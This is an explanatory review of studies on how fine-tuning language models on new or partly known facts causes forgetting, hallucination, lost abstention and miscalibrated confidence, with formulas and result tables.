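A parent model has already been trained on text about most subjects, so a study of how a language model learns its first facts about a subject has to start before fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer, and a typical run covered 64,000 people. They tested the models on biographies with new wording, so the models couldn't succeed just by memorising sentences.

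The models learned in three phases. First, they quickly learned how common each answer was in the whole population. Their predictions then stopped improving for a while, and for longer when there were more people to learn about. Finally, they began to connect names with facts, and at about the same time they became overconfident about people they had never encountered.

### What an honest guess looks like

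To detect that overconfidence, Zucchet and colleagues needed to know what a model should predict about a person missing from its training data. Training scores each prediction by its loss, −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a lower loss is better. If 50 universities have equal numbers of graduates, a model that has learned this but nothing about the person gets its lowest average loss by giving each university a probability of 2%. Its loss is then ln 50, or about 3.91.

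Zucchet and colleagues call this the "no knowledge" baseline. When some answers are more common than others, the baseline is the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of people with answer i. If a model gives answer i a probability q_i for a stranger, its average loss works out as

loss = H + Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

The second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true shares. A model therefore can't beat the baseline on strangers, and any excess over the baseline measures how far its probabilities are from those shares.

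During the plateau the models matched the baseline, so their probabilities accurately reflected how little they knew. Soon after the plateau ended, their loss on 16,000 people they had never seen rose above the baseline. In the example with 50 universities, a model might put 70% on one university and divide the rest evenly among the other 49. Its loss would be 5.00 instead of 3.91, and it would be 70% confident in answers that were right 2% of the time.

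This is the closest machine counterpart to a beginner's overconfidence. The model's confidence is appropriately low at first, but after it learns about some people, its confidence becomes too high for people it hasn't learned about. The GPS trainees were similarly overconfident about material their course hadn't covered. Zucchet and colleagues also measured confidence, whereas most research on new facts counts only wrong answers. They don't describe a later stage when the overconfidence fades, so their result supports the rise in overconfidence that the human studies predict, but not the later fall. Their models were also tiny, at 44 million parameters, and weren't trained for conversation. The only way these models could indicate uncertainty was by spreading probability over many answers.

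The models were overconfident, but they remained less confident about unfamiliar people than about people they had learned about. Their confidence was therefore still of some use in identifying which answers to distrust.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned a trained model on biographies of new people. Its accuracy on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made this worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss of knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the original training data was much safer. Accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the rapid collapse. Whether a specialist model loses knowledge this way may therefore depend on how much of its training material is new to the original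 model.

### Sorting known facts from unknown ones

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced SliCK, a method for testing whether a model already knows a fact. SliCK puts each question to the model before fine-tuning, using ten different sets of four sample questions and answers. For each set, it records the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most likely next word, plus 16 answers generated with some random variation. The paper applied SliCK to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using short factual questions drawn from Wikidata.

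| Category | What the parent model does | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Its likeliest answer is always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Its likeliest answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Its likeliest answer is never right, but a varied one sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% |

The first three categories count as known. "Where is Benedict located?" was unknown because the model produced answers such as Louisiana and New Mexico but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. The sorting seems to work, since the models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right even after fine-tuning on other questions.

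Gekhman and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown examples, and tested it on separate questions. The model learned the unknown examples far more slowly than the known ones. When half the examples were unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the training set, it had learned all the examples and its test accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

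Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, which here took five to ten passes through the training data. When training stopped there, removing the examples the model didn't already know barely changed the result. Those examples did harm only once the model had learned them. The same few thousand questions can be harmless after five passes and damaging after fifty, so the harm depends on the number of passes as well as the number of examples.

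The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown. Accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% with early stopping to 55.8% after 50 passes, while accuracy on unknown test questions rose only from 0.6% to 3.2%. The model therefore gained almost nothing beyond the training examples themselves.

A simple equation fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

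where K is the number of known examples the model had learned, as a share of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. Learning an unknown example thus cost slightly more than learning a known one gained. The harm also reached kinds of question that were absent from the training material, though there the coefficient for unknown examples was only −3.0. Training on where places are could lower accuracy on who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to produce answers without any basis in its existing knowledge.

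These results show that the model made more errors, but Gekhman and colleagues didn't measure its confidence in them. In the main experiments the model answered every question, so any question it no longer got right counted as an error, whether its confidence in the answer was 15% or 95%.

Facts that the parent model half knows are the most useful to train on. Training on "maybe known" facts gave an accuracy of 43.6%, against 40.5% for highly known ones. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained two other models only on half-known facts, then sorted all their questions again by how well each model knew the answers. Of the weakly known facts, none of which were in the training material, 31% moved up at least one category in Qwen2-7B and 43% in LLaMA3-8B. But 9% of Qwen2-7B's highly known facts fell to weakly known or unknown, against 1% for LLaMA3-8B. Some of this movement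 is chance, because the sorting relies on random samples, but it is still evidence that partial training can improve answers to untaught questions and that two models can react quite differently to the same kind of material.

### Losing facts the parent knew

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts that it had reliably known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% in the first pass or two as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop. However, a model's confidence can rise while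 its accuracy stays stable, even when it trains only on what it already knows.

Two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, ended at 85–86% accuracy with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them. Accuracy on half-known facts fell more, by 18 to 19 points. This is a problem for specialist models, because much of a specialist field probably consists of facts that are half-known to a general model.

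Training only on well-known facts also had a drawback. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 16% to 5%, but it stayed at about 14% when the training data also included unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on well-known facts makes weakly known ones harder to retrieve.

The effect was smaller with ordinary training material. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general requests and replies in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9%, then fell to 79.5%. The final accuracy was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below the parent model, a difference of about six questions out of 229. Someone who compared only the parent and finished models could easily miss the decline.

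### Why one fact disturbs another

There are three main explanations for the forgetting. One is that a model can store only so many facts, so new ones push out old ones. Another is that every training example contains an answer, including examples about facts the model hasn't learned, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has a basis for doing so. The third is that learning a new fact interferes with the stored facts that most resemble it.

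To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two intermediate sets used realistic names with one or two pieces replaced by random ones. The table gives the results for 10,000 invented places of each kind. Similarity is how closely the parent model's internal representation of the names matched that of real cities, where 1 means identical in direction.

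| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Training on a million invented places lowered the model's score by 39 points when the places had name-like labels and by no more than about four when they had random identifiers, although the model learned every invented fact in both cases. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones made almost no difference, so the damage came from the names in the questions rather than the answers.

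This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause of the forgetting, because a million facts should take up roughly the same amount of room whichever kind of name is used. It also counts against habit, because the model got the same practice in answering questions about places it didn't know in both versions.

But the experiment can't rule out habit as a cause of confident guessing. The parent knew the facts behind all the test questions, so always answering was the right policy. The habit would do harm on questions where the parent would have been unsure or said "I don't know", which Kaplan and colleagues didn't test here. An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues suggests that the answers a model is trained to copy do matter. When they replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know", the model declined about four in ten test questions, and longer training no longer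 lowered its accuracy on the rest.

Interference fits the results best. Kaplan and colleagues explain it with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject, such as Milan, has a list of numbers k (its "key") and each possible answer has a list of numbers u. The memory gives every answer a score for each subject, and the highest score wins. A training step on a new fact about subject j, with answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

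change = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the size of the training step, ū is the average of the answers' lists weighted by the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two lists point in the same direction. The middle factor is how strongly the lesson favours answer y. The last is how much the two subjects resemble each other. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, and if Greece overtakes Italy, the model has lost a fact it used to know. Facts whose right answer led by only a little would fall first, which would explain why the half-known ones suffered most.

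The equation ranks the cases in the table correctly but does less well when the number of facts varies. Kaplan and colleagues derive from it that forgetting should increase with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old one. Using the measured similarities, this product is at least twenty times as large for a million random identifiers as for 10,000 name-like places, so the identifiers should do more damage. They did less, about four points compared with ten. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative, and the similarity that matters may be narrower than the one they measured. This result doesn't rule out interference, but the formula isn't yet good enough to predict how much damage a particular training set will do.

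It is also unclear whether "similar" means similar in meaning, since Bergadena has no meaning and is only made of familiar pieces. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) rewrote their test tasks to separate similar wording from similar meaning. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points when the wording stayed close to a task that had taught new facts, and by six or seven when it was different. Whether the tasks meant the same thing made little difference in either case. This might explain why the damage in Gekhman's experiments spread to other kinds of question, since short factual questions tend to be worded alike.

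Dang and colleagues propose that changes in attention also cause these errors. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much weight each earlier word gets. In their experiments, learning unknown facts reduced models' attention to the name in a question, which gave the surrounding words more influence. Zucchet and colleagues, however, found that attention barely changed during fine-tuning. They also reproduced the forgetting in a small network that has no attention, so the forgetting doesn't require a change in attention. Dang and colleagues reduced the errors by holding the outputs of attention steady during training, but on real-world questions the errors fell even though attention to names dropped further. Attention may contribute to the problem in some models, but it looks like a secondary cause.

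Another of their results is more relevant to partial domain training. They replaced some or all of the facts of one type, such as university degrees, with unknown ones. The damage was much worse when the training set contained no known facts of that type, even if it contained few unknown ones. Specialist material often introduces entirely new types of fact. For example, a parent model may never have seen a torque setting for a particular turbine before it is trained on a few hundred of them.

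### When a familiar name replaces "I don't know"

Interference explains how a model loses right answers, but not why it would stop abstaining. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that could explain the latter. It traced the internal steps that determined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, an instruction-tuned model, answered a question, and found that the model declined by default. A group of internal signals representing "can't answer" was active unless signals for a familiar person or thing suppressed it. The model answered when asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

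When the researchers switched on the "known answer" signals for Michael Batkin by hand, the model claimed that he played chess, which is evidence that the signals help cause the behaviour. Familiarity can also switch off the default without intervention if the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The model then makes up something plausible.

Partial domain training could plausibly trigger this mechanism. A few hundred maintenance records would make the names of a turbine's parts familiar to the model without supplying most of the facts about them. But Anthropic did not test fine-tuning, and its method captures only a fraction of what a model computes. The account also addresses whether a model answers, not how confident it is in its answers.

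Fine-tuning a model on a few new facts can quickly stop it from declining questions. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. Before training, the model declined 3,189 of 21,036 factual questions. After learning one new fact, it declined 758, and after ten it declined none. By their breakdown, the model began reliably giving correct answers to only about two dozen of the questions it had declined before training.

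The new facts may not be the cause, because refusals also fell to zero when the model trained on one new fact and ten it already knew. Every example paired a question with a short answer, so the model may have learned that format, which would fit the habit explanation. The training was also intense, with ten passes at a high learning rate. Pletenev and colleagues describe the resulting models as more confident, but they counted refusals and did not measure the probability the models assigned to each answer.

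### What a tester would see

The clearest sign of interference is that a fine-tuned model gets questions wrong that the original model reliably got right. An overall score can hide these losses, because fine-tuning also teaches the question format and can raise accuracy on other questions. The losses should be worst for facts that the original model recalled inconsistently, and for questions whose names or wording resemble the fine-tuning material.

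When Pletenev and colleagues taught their model 500 new facts, it forgot some well-known ones, and in between a fifth and a quarter of those cases it gave an answer from the training set instead. In the run with ten new facts, the number of different answers the model gave fell by more than half. In runs of that size, a single answer, the French town of Alençon, came up 9,393 times. A specialist model that keeps naming the same few parts or statutes, whatever the question, may have the same problem.

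Confidence could help tell the causes apart, though none of these experiments tested this. If interference has only just pushed Greece ahead of Italy, the two scores are close, so the model should give Greece at most about 50%. This mistake would lower accuracy but wouldn't add to the errors made at 90% confidence, at least until further training widened the lead. Falling confidence on facts the parent knew well would therefore be an early sign of interference. The overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues found would instead appear as high confidence about people, parts or cases that the training never covered. Asking about invented ones is a simple way to check for it, because no specific answer can be right.

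## How confidence and accuracy move apart as fine-tuning continues

During fine-tuning, a model's confidence can keep rising long after its accuracy stops improving. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tracked both in Llama3-8B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta. They used Gekhman's SliCK method to sort the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of school science, and kept only the highly known and the unknown ones. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the option letter it chose.

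When the model was trained only on known examples, its accuracy on the test questions levelled off at about 200 training steps, but its confidence kept rising. When it was trained only on unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together. The model trained on known examples ended up with an average confidence above 85% in both its right and wrong answers, so its confidence was less useful for telling them apart. At step 600, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown examples.

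Across the six training sets, calibration got worse as the share of known examples rose, and replacing only a fifth of the unknown examples with known ones worsened it. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with three other models, on mathematics questions, and on medical exam questions with the answer options removed. However, they don't report how well calibrated Llama3-8B was before fine-tuning, so their results allow comparisons between the training sets but can't show whether any of them made the model's calibration worse than it was originally.

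### Why confidence keeps rising

Confidence and accuracy move apart because of the training loss, −ln(q), which depends only on the probability q that the model gives the right answer. The model gets a four-option question right once the right option has the highest probability, say 40% against 20% for each of the others. The loss is then 0.92. It would fall to 0.11 if q reached 90% and to 0.01 at 99%, so training keeps raising q even though the answer is already right. The upward push on the right option's score is proportional to 1 − q, which shrinks as q rises but never reaches zero.

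This would do little harm if it affected only the training questions, but the same parameters also produce the answers to new questions. Imagine a simplified model that has the same confidence c in every answer and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other three options. It gets all its training questions right, and 80% of new ones. Its average losses are

training questions: −ln c

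new questions: −0.8 ln c − 0.2 ln((1 − c) / 3)

The loss on training questions is lowest when the model's confidence, c, is 100%, while the loss on new questions is lowest when c is 80%, where the model is calibrated. If training raises c from 80% to 99% and accuracy on new questions stays at 80%, the loss on training questions falls from 0.22 to 0.01 and the loss on new questions rises from 0.72 to 1.15.

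A model reaches this stage almost immediately on known examples. It already answers them correctly, so training can reduce the loss almost only by raising the model's confidence. On unknown examples, training first has to change the answer.

Rising loss on held-out questions while accuracy holds steady is a sign of growing overconfidence. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) reports this pattern after only a couple of passes through the training data. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), which tested LLaMA2-7B every 1,000 steps on six common-sense tasks, found that the loss became very large as training went on.

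Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, saw a related effect in mathematics. They trained the base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems and tested it on 500 new ones. Over four passes through the training problems, the share of new problems it solved in one attempt rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. The model concentrated its probability on fewer answers, and by the end only a small portion of its highly confident answers were right. Near the end of the first pass, further training on the easiest problems had already begun to lower its success over many attempts. This fits Wang's result, although Chen and colleagues sorted problems by their official difficulty rather than by what the model knew.

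### How unknown examples can both help and harm

Wang's findings seem to contradict the experiments in which learning unknown facts made a model forget known ones, possibly because the studies measured different things. Gekhman's and Kaplan's groups counted wrong answers, in Kaplan's case on facts the parent model had known. Wang's group compared confidence with accuracy on the task they were training the model to do.

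Both results can hold for the same pair of models. Suppose two versions of a model each answer 100 questions. The version trained on unknown examples gives 20 answers at 95% confidence, of which 19 are right, and 80 at 51%, of which 41 are right. The version trained on known examples gives 80 answers at 95% confidence, of which 64 are right, and 20 at 55%, of which 11 are right. The second version makes fewer errors overall (25 rather than 40) but more errors at 95% confidence (16 rather than 1).

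This explanation is probably correct, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement between two studies about accuracy on the trained task. In Gekhman's experiments, learning known examples raised accuracy on new questions of the same kinds, and learning unknown ones lowered it. But Wang and colleagues found that accuracy consistently improved as they removed known examples.

The difference may come from the material. Gekhman's questions were about separate facts, such as where a town is, so learning one answer doesn't help with another. OpenBookQA has 5,957 questions based on 1,326 science facts, about 4.5 per fact, so correcting one mistake can help with several other questions. If what the model learns carries over to new questions, accuracy can rise along with confidence. In Zucchet's invented biographies, nothing about one person helped with another, and the models became overconfident. Wang's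 results on medical questions, many of which presumably test isolated facts, are some evidence that the benefit extends beyond shared principles, but they don't show that new facts generally improve calibration.

"Unknown" also means something different on a multiple-choice test. A model guessing among four options would pick the right one at least once in SliCK's many tries, so the unknown questions must be ones where it consistently chose a wrong option. Training on them therefore contradicts the model's answers, which resembles the feedback in the zombie task.

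Nobody seems to have tested the reconciliation directly, by measuring both confidence and the loss of old facts in the same models.

### Choosing training examples

Deleting the known examples doesn't reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge, another set of school science questions, but got worse on OpenBookQA.

Leaving known examples out of the training data could also increase forgetting. When Pletenev and colleagues taught their model ten new facts on their own, its answers became less reliable on 24.5% of their questions. Adding ten well-known facts for each new one reduced this to 15.8%. Known examples may protect old knowledge while making the model overconfident, so how many to include would depend on whether users ask mostly about the new material or about everything else.

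Half-known examples might avoid the dilemma. Gekhman's models were most accurate when trained on them, but Wang and colleagues left such examples out of their diagnostic sets, so the effect on confidence is unknown.

The evidence for stopping early is more consistent than the evidence for any particular mixture. In Wang's run on known examples, training past step 200 raised confidence but hardly improved accuracy, and in Gekhman's experiments the unknown examples did little harm until the model had learned them. A team that chooses its stopping point by accuracy alone can't tell step 200 from step 600 in a run like Wang's, but the loss on held-out questions would normally show the difference.

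### When the parent is already overconfident

Specialist models are often fine-tuned from a model that has already been through preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of replies and train it towards the one that people or other models preferred. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that this makes models favour one reply too strongly. On multiple-choice questions, the models then strongly prefer one option whether or not it is right.

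They fine-tuned four such models on 3,000 questions from a medical exam, a test of 57 academic subjects and OpenBookQA, then tested them on 2,000 other questions from the same sources. One form of training calculated the loss only on the answer letter. The other also trained the model to predict the question text, which Xiao and colleagues intended to teach it more about the field. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then ECE.

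| Model | Parent | Trained on answers only | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 62.3%, 0.195 | 64.1%, 0.024 | 89.6%, 0.088 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.4%, 0.142 | 44.8%, 0.038 | 83.2%, 0.122 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 62.1%, 0.156 | 66.1%, 0.054 | 88.5%, 0.100 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3%, 0.201 | 65.1%, 0.065 | 90.9%, 0.098 |

Training on answers reduced calibration error by 65% to 88% and changed accuracy only slightly. This is direct evidence against the worry about partial training, and unlike Wang's experiment, it includes the parent models for comparison. Training on the questions as well made the models much more accurate and brought back some of the calibration error, but every model was still better calibrated than its parent.

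Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with a critical accuracy, the highest accuracy a model could reach while perfectly calibrated. Below it, in the "calibratable" regime, fine-tuning can in principle remove all calibration error without making the model less accurate, but above it, in the "non-calibratable" regime, some error must remain. If the critical accuracy were 60% and a model reached 70%, its calibration error would be above zero and at most 0.20 according to their bounds.

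Xiao and colleagues describe models as entering the second regime when developers fine-tune them further for performance. But the two regimes come from different training losses, and the researchers don't follow a single run from one to the other. It is also true by definition that a model above the critical accuracy can't be perfectly calibrated, because the critical accuracy is defined as the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. Nobody knows what that accuracy is for a real model, and Xiao and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

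They tried to reduce the calibration error in the more accurate models by adding a penalty for it to the loss. At their recommended setting, three of the four models lost three to eight points of accuracy, and their calibration error barely changed. This might reflect a real limit, or the penalty might just not have worked well.

The highly accurate versions also look better on confident errors. The Llama version trained on questions and answers was wrong on 10.4% of questions, so it can't have made more than 10.4 confident errors per 100 questions at any confidence level. The model it was fine-tuned from was wrong on 37.7%. These results call for some caution, because a jump like Vicuna's from 43% to 83% is surprisingly large for 3,000 examples. Near-duplicate questions in the training and test sets are one possible explanation.

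Training on answers calibrated Xiao's models so well that it is odd that Wang's ordinary fine-tuning, also on multiple-choice questions, left Llama3-8B with an ECE of 0.112 on OpenBookQA and Mistral-7B with 0.259. Wang's learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, was twelve times Xiao's. Xiao's runs may therefore correspond to an early part of Wang's, before confidence exceeded accuracy, but the two groups also used different versions of the models and different mixtures of questions.

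If we read the columns of Xiao's table as stages of training, overconfidence first falls and then partly returns. The human studies suggest that people's overconfidence rises first and then falls. This difference is probably due in large part to the starting points. Beginners in the zombie task started out slightly underconfident, so early success could only push them towards overconfidence. Preference training had already made Xiao's models overconfident, so domain training had overconfidence to reduce.

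### Changing the amount of training

Khan and Misri (2026) ran the most detailed experiment on the amount of fine-tuning, in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned Laya, a small model that chooses among named options instead of writing text, for example to decide which department should handle a customer's message. The training examples and the 1,065 test questions came from the same language model. Khan and Misri trained Laya on seven amounts of data, making four passes over each. They also trained it for longer on two of the smaller sets, so that it received about as many parameter updates (160) as with the full set.

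| Training examples | Accuracy, four passes | ECE, four passes | Accuracy, about 160 updates | ECE, about 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 74.3% | 0.067 | 76.2% | 0.206 |
| 281 | 74.6% | 0.096 | – | – |
| 564 | 79.8% | 0.041 | 80.6% | 0.131 |
| 987 | 82.7% | 0.052 | – | – |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 0.062 | – | – |
| 2,108 | 87.0% | 0.061 | – | – |
| 2,818 | 86.9% | 0.070 | 86.9% | 0.070 |

With four passes over the training data, calibration error shows no clear trend as the number of examples grows, and Khan and Misri say the differences are about as large as those between repeated runs. With the number of updates held constant, calibration error falls steadily as examples are added. Going through the same 143 examples 54 times instead of four tripled the calibration error and raised accuracy by 1.9 points, a gain that could be due to chance. In this experiment, a small training set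 seriously harmed calibration only when the model saw it many times.

The result fits the explanation based on the training loss, but each of the two longer trainings was run only once. The training program also adjusts Laya's confidence automatically after each run, so the unadjusted figures could be worse. Khan and Misri report Laya's accuracy before fine-tuning, 69.4%, but not its calibration error at that stage.

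They also replaced some training answers with wrong ones. Laya's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with the right answers, and 12.3 points below it when a random fifth of the answers were wrong. This is more evidence that contradictory examples hold confidence down, although the wrong answers were also in the data the program used to adjust confidence.

Wang's tables also cover four models fine-tuned on the small and medium versions of Winogrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, which have 580 and 2,258 training examples. All four models were more accurate and better calibrated after training on the larger set, though the improvement in calibration was negligible for Llama2-13B. For Llama3-8B, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 84.5%, while ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.148. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence was about 98.5% after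 the smaller set and 99.3% after the larger one. Confidence would then have been close to its ceiling after 580 examples, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would have narrowed because accuracy rose, as it did late in the zombie task.

The experiment whose results most resemble the whole human curve involved no fine-tuning. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put between zero and eight worked examples before a question. Without examples, the base model LLaMA-30B answered 38.6% of OpenBookQA questions correctly, with an ECE of only 0.036. With two examples, accuracy rose to 60.4% and ECE to 0.255. With eight, accuracy reached 66.2% and ECE fell to 0.191, still far above its starting value.

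The pattern varied by task. When the model judged whether film reviews were positive, ECE doubled with one example and returned to its original level with eight. On a common-sense test, it rose from 0.048 to 0.290 with two examples and stayed there. When the model sorted news stories by topic, ECE fell immediately from 0.261 to 0.043. ECE rose most where the model started out unsure and well calibrated, and fell most where it started out badly calibrated. Together with Xiao's results, this suggests that the parent model's calibration largely determines whether the first examples improve or worsen it.

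Repetition worsened calibration here too. On the film reviews, the smaller LLaMA-7B had an ECE of 0.064 when given eight different examples, compared with 0.111 and 0.219 for two ways of repeating a single example.

There is less evidence on how the amount of training affects abstention. Pletenev's model no longer declined any questions after training on ten new facts, far fewer than any real specialist model would be trained on. Studies of specialist fields often vary the amount of training but measure only accuracy. *Domaino1s* (2025) trained a legal model on 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples and found average accuracy of 78.3%, 78.3% and 78.9%. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which used American bar exam questions, found that Llama 3 did best after 20 examples and Llama 2 after 225. Neither result shows whether the models' confidence changed with more training.

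A search found no experiment that fine-tunes one model on increasing amounts of specialist material and measures its calibration both before fine-tuning and at each amount. Without one, we can't say whether overconfidence in fine-tuned models peaks at an intermediate amount, or what that amount would be.

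## Choosing a fair comparison for a specialist model

Most evidence on real specialist models comes from comparing a finished specialist with another model. The result depends heavily on which other model is used, because "no training" can mean several things.

A base model lacks both assistant training and domain training, so only a comparison with the specialist's instruction-tuned parent isolates the effect of domain training. A stronger general model, perhaps a newer one from another company, is the right comparison for a buyer choosing between products. But it differs from the specialist in size, age and original training data, so comparing the two reveals little about that effect. A comparison with a system that always abstains shows whether the specialist is worth using at all, given the harm its mistakes can do.

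### Calibration error from general training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how much calibration error a model acquires before domain training. They tested six models, each released in both a base and an instruction-tuned version, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They ran the instruction-tuned versions both on plain text and with the chat template, the markers that format text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The table gives the ECE of each version.

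| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain text | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE.

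Suppose a firm makes a tax assistant from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the assistant has an ECE of 0.12 on the same questions. Its calibration error is nearly double the base model's but more than a quarter lower than the chat model's. The comparison with the chat model is the fair one, and the improvement is plausible because Xiao and colleagues found that domain fine-tuning reduced calibration error in preference-trained models.

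No standard correction would make a comparison with the base model fair. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.05 from base model to chat assistant in Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.36 in Gemma 3 4B, so subtracting the average increase would be badly misleading for both models.

These figures aren't comparable with most others in this field, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored the probability of all four options instead of only the chosen one. If the four probabilities add up to 100%, average confidence and the share of options that are right are both 25% for any model, so the overconfidence gap would be zero. Their ECE therefore shows whether a model's probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough.

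Asking models to state their confidence doesn't remove the problem. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each option in turn, average ECE was high, at 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the chat assistants. They also found that models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, depending on the confidence measure. A tester who lets the specialist rate its own answers but pastes the parent's answers into the question could mistake this difference for an effect of training.

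### A matched pair in medicine

Among studies that compare a specialist's confidence with its parent's, *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) has the most closely matched pair. It tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a medical version of it, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical. The medical version's developers, Tsinghua C3I, list the Instruct model as its parent in their description, *UltraMedical*.

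Keng and Sun built two tests from the notes in patients' health records. In the first, which had 1,495 questions, the model was given a medical term in a note and chose its meaning from five definitions, four of them deliberately similar to the right one. In the second, which had 2,990 questions, the model decided whether a term in a note was jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand. Half of the terms were jargon, so guessing would get 50%. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Its last three rows cover only the jargon questions that exactly one model got wrong.

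| | Parent | Medical version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on definitions | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) |
| Accuracy on spotting jargon | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |
| Errors the other model avoided | 197 | 368 |
| Of these, ordinary terms called jargon | 1 | 367 |
| Average margin of these errors | 1.64 | 3.04 |

On definitions, the intervals overlap and the two-point difference may well be chance. On jargon, the medical version was clearly worse, and it also seems to have been surer of its mistakes. The margin is the distance between the model's scores for its two options. With only two options, a margin m corresponds to a confidence of

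confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The parent's average margin of 1.64 corresponds to 84% confidence, and the medical version's 3.04 to 95%. If each model made an error at its average margin, only the medical version's would count as a confident error at a 90% threshold.

But these margins cover only the mistakes that one model made and the other didn't. The accuracy figures imply that the medical version made about 1,400 mistakes on jargon and the parent about 1,230, with about 1,035 in common. The margins therefore describe roughly a quarter of the medical version's mistakes and a sixth of the parent's, so we can't tell from them how many confident errors either model made in total.

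In 367 of its 368 errors, the medical version called an ordinary term, such as "tablet" or "addiction", jargon. This looks more like a bias towards one answer than a general loss of self-assessment. If fine-tuning only added a constant to the score for "jargon", the model would make more errors on ordinary terms, with wider margins, and fewer on real jargon.

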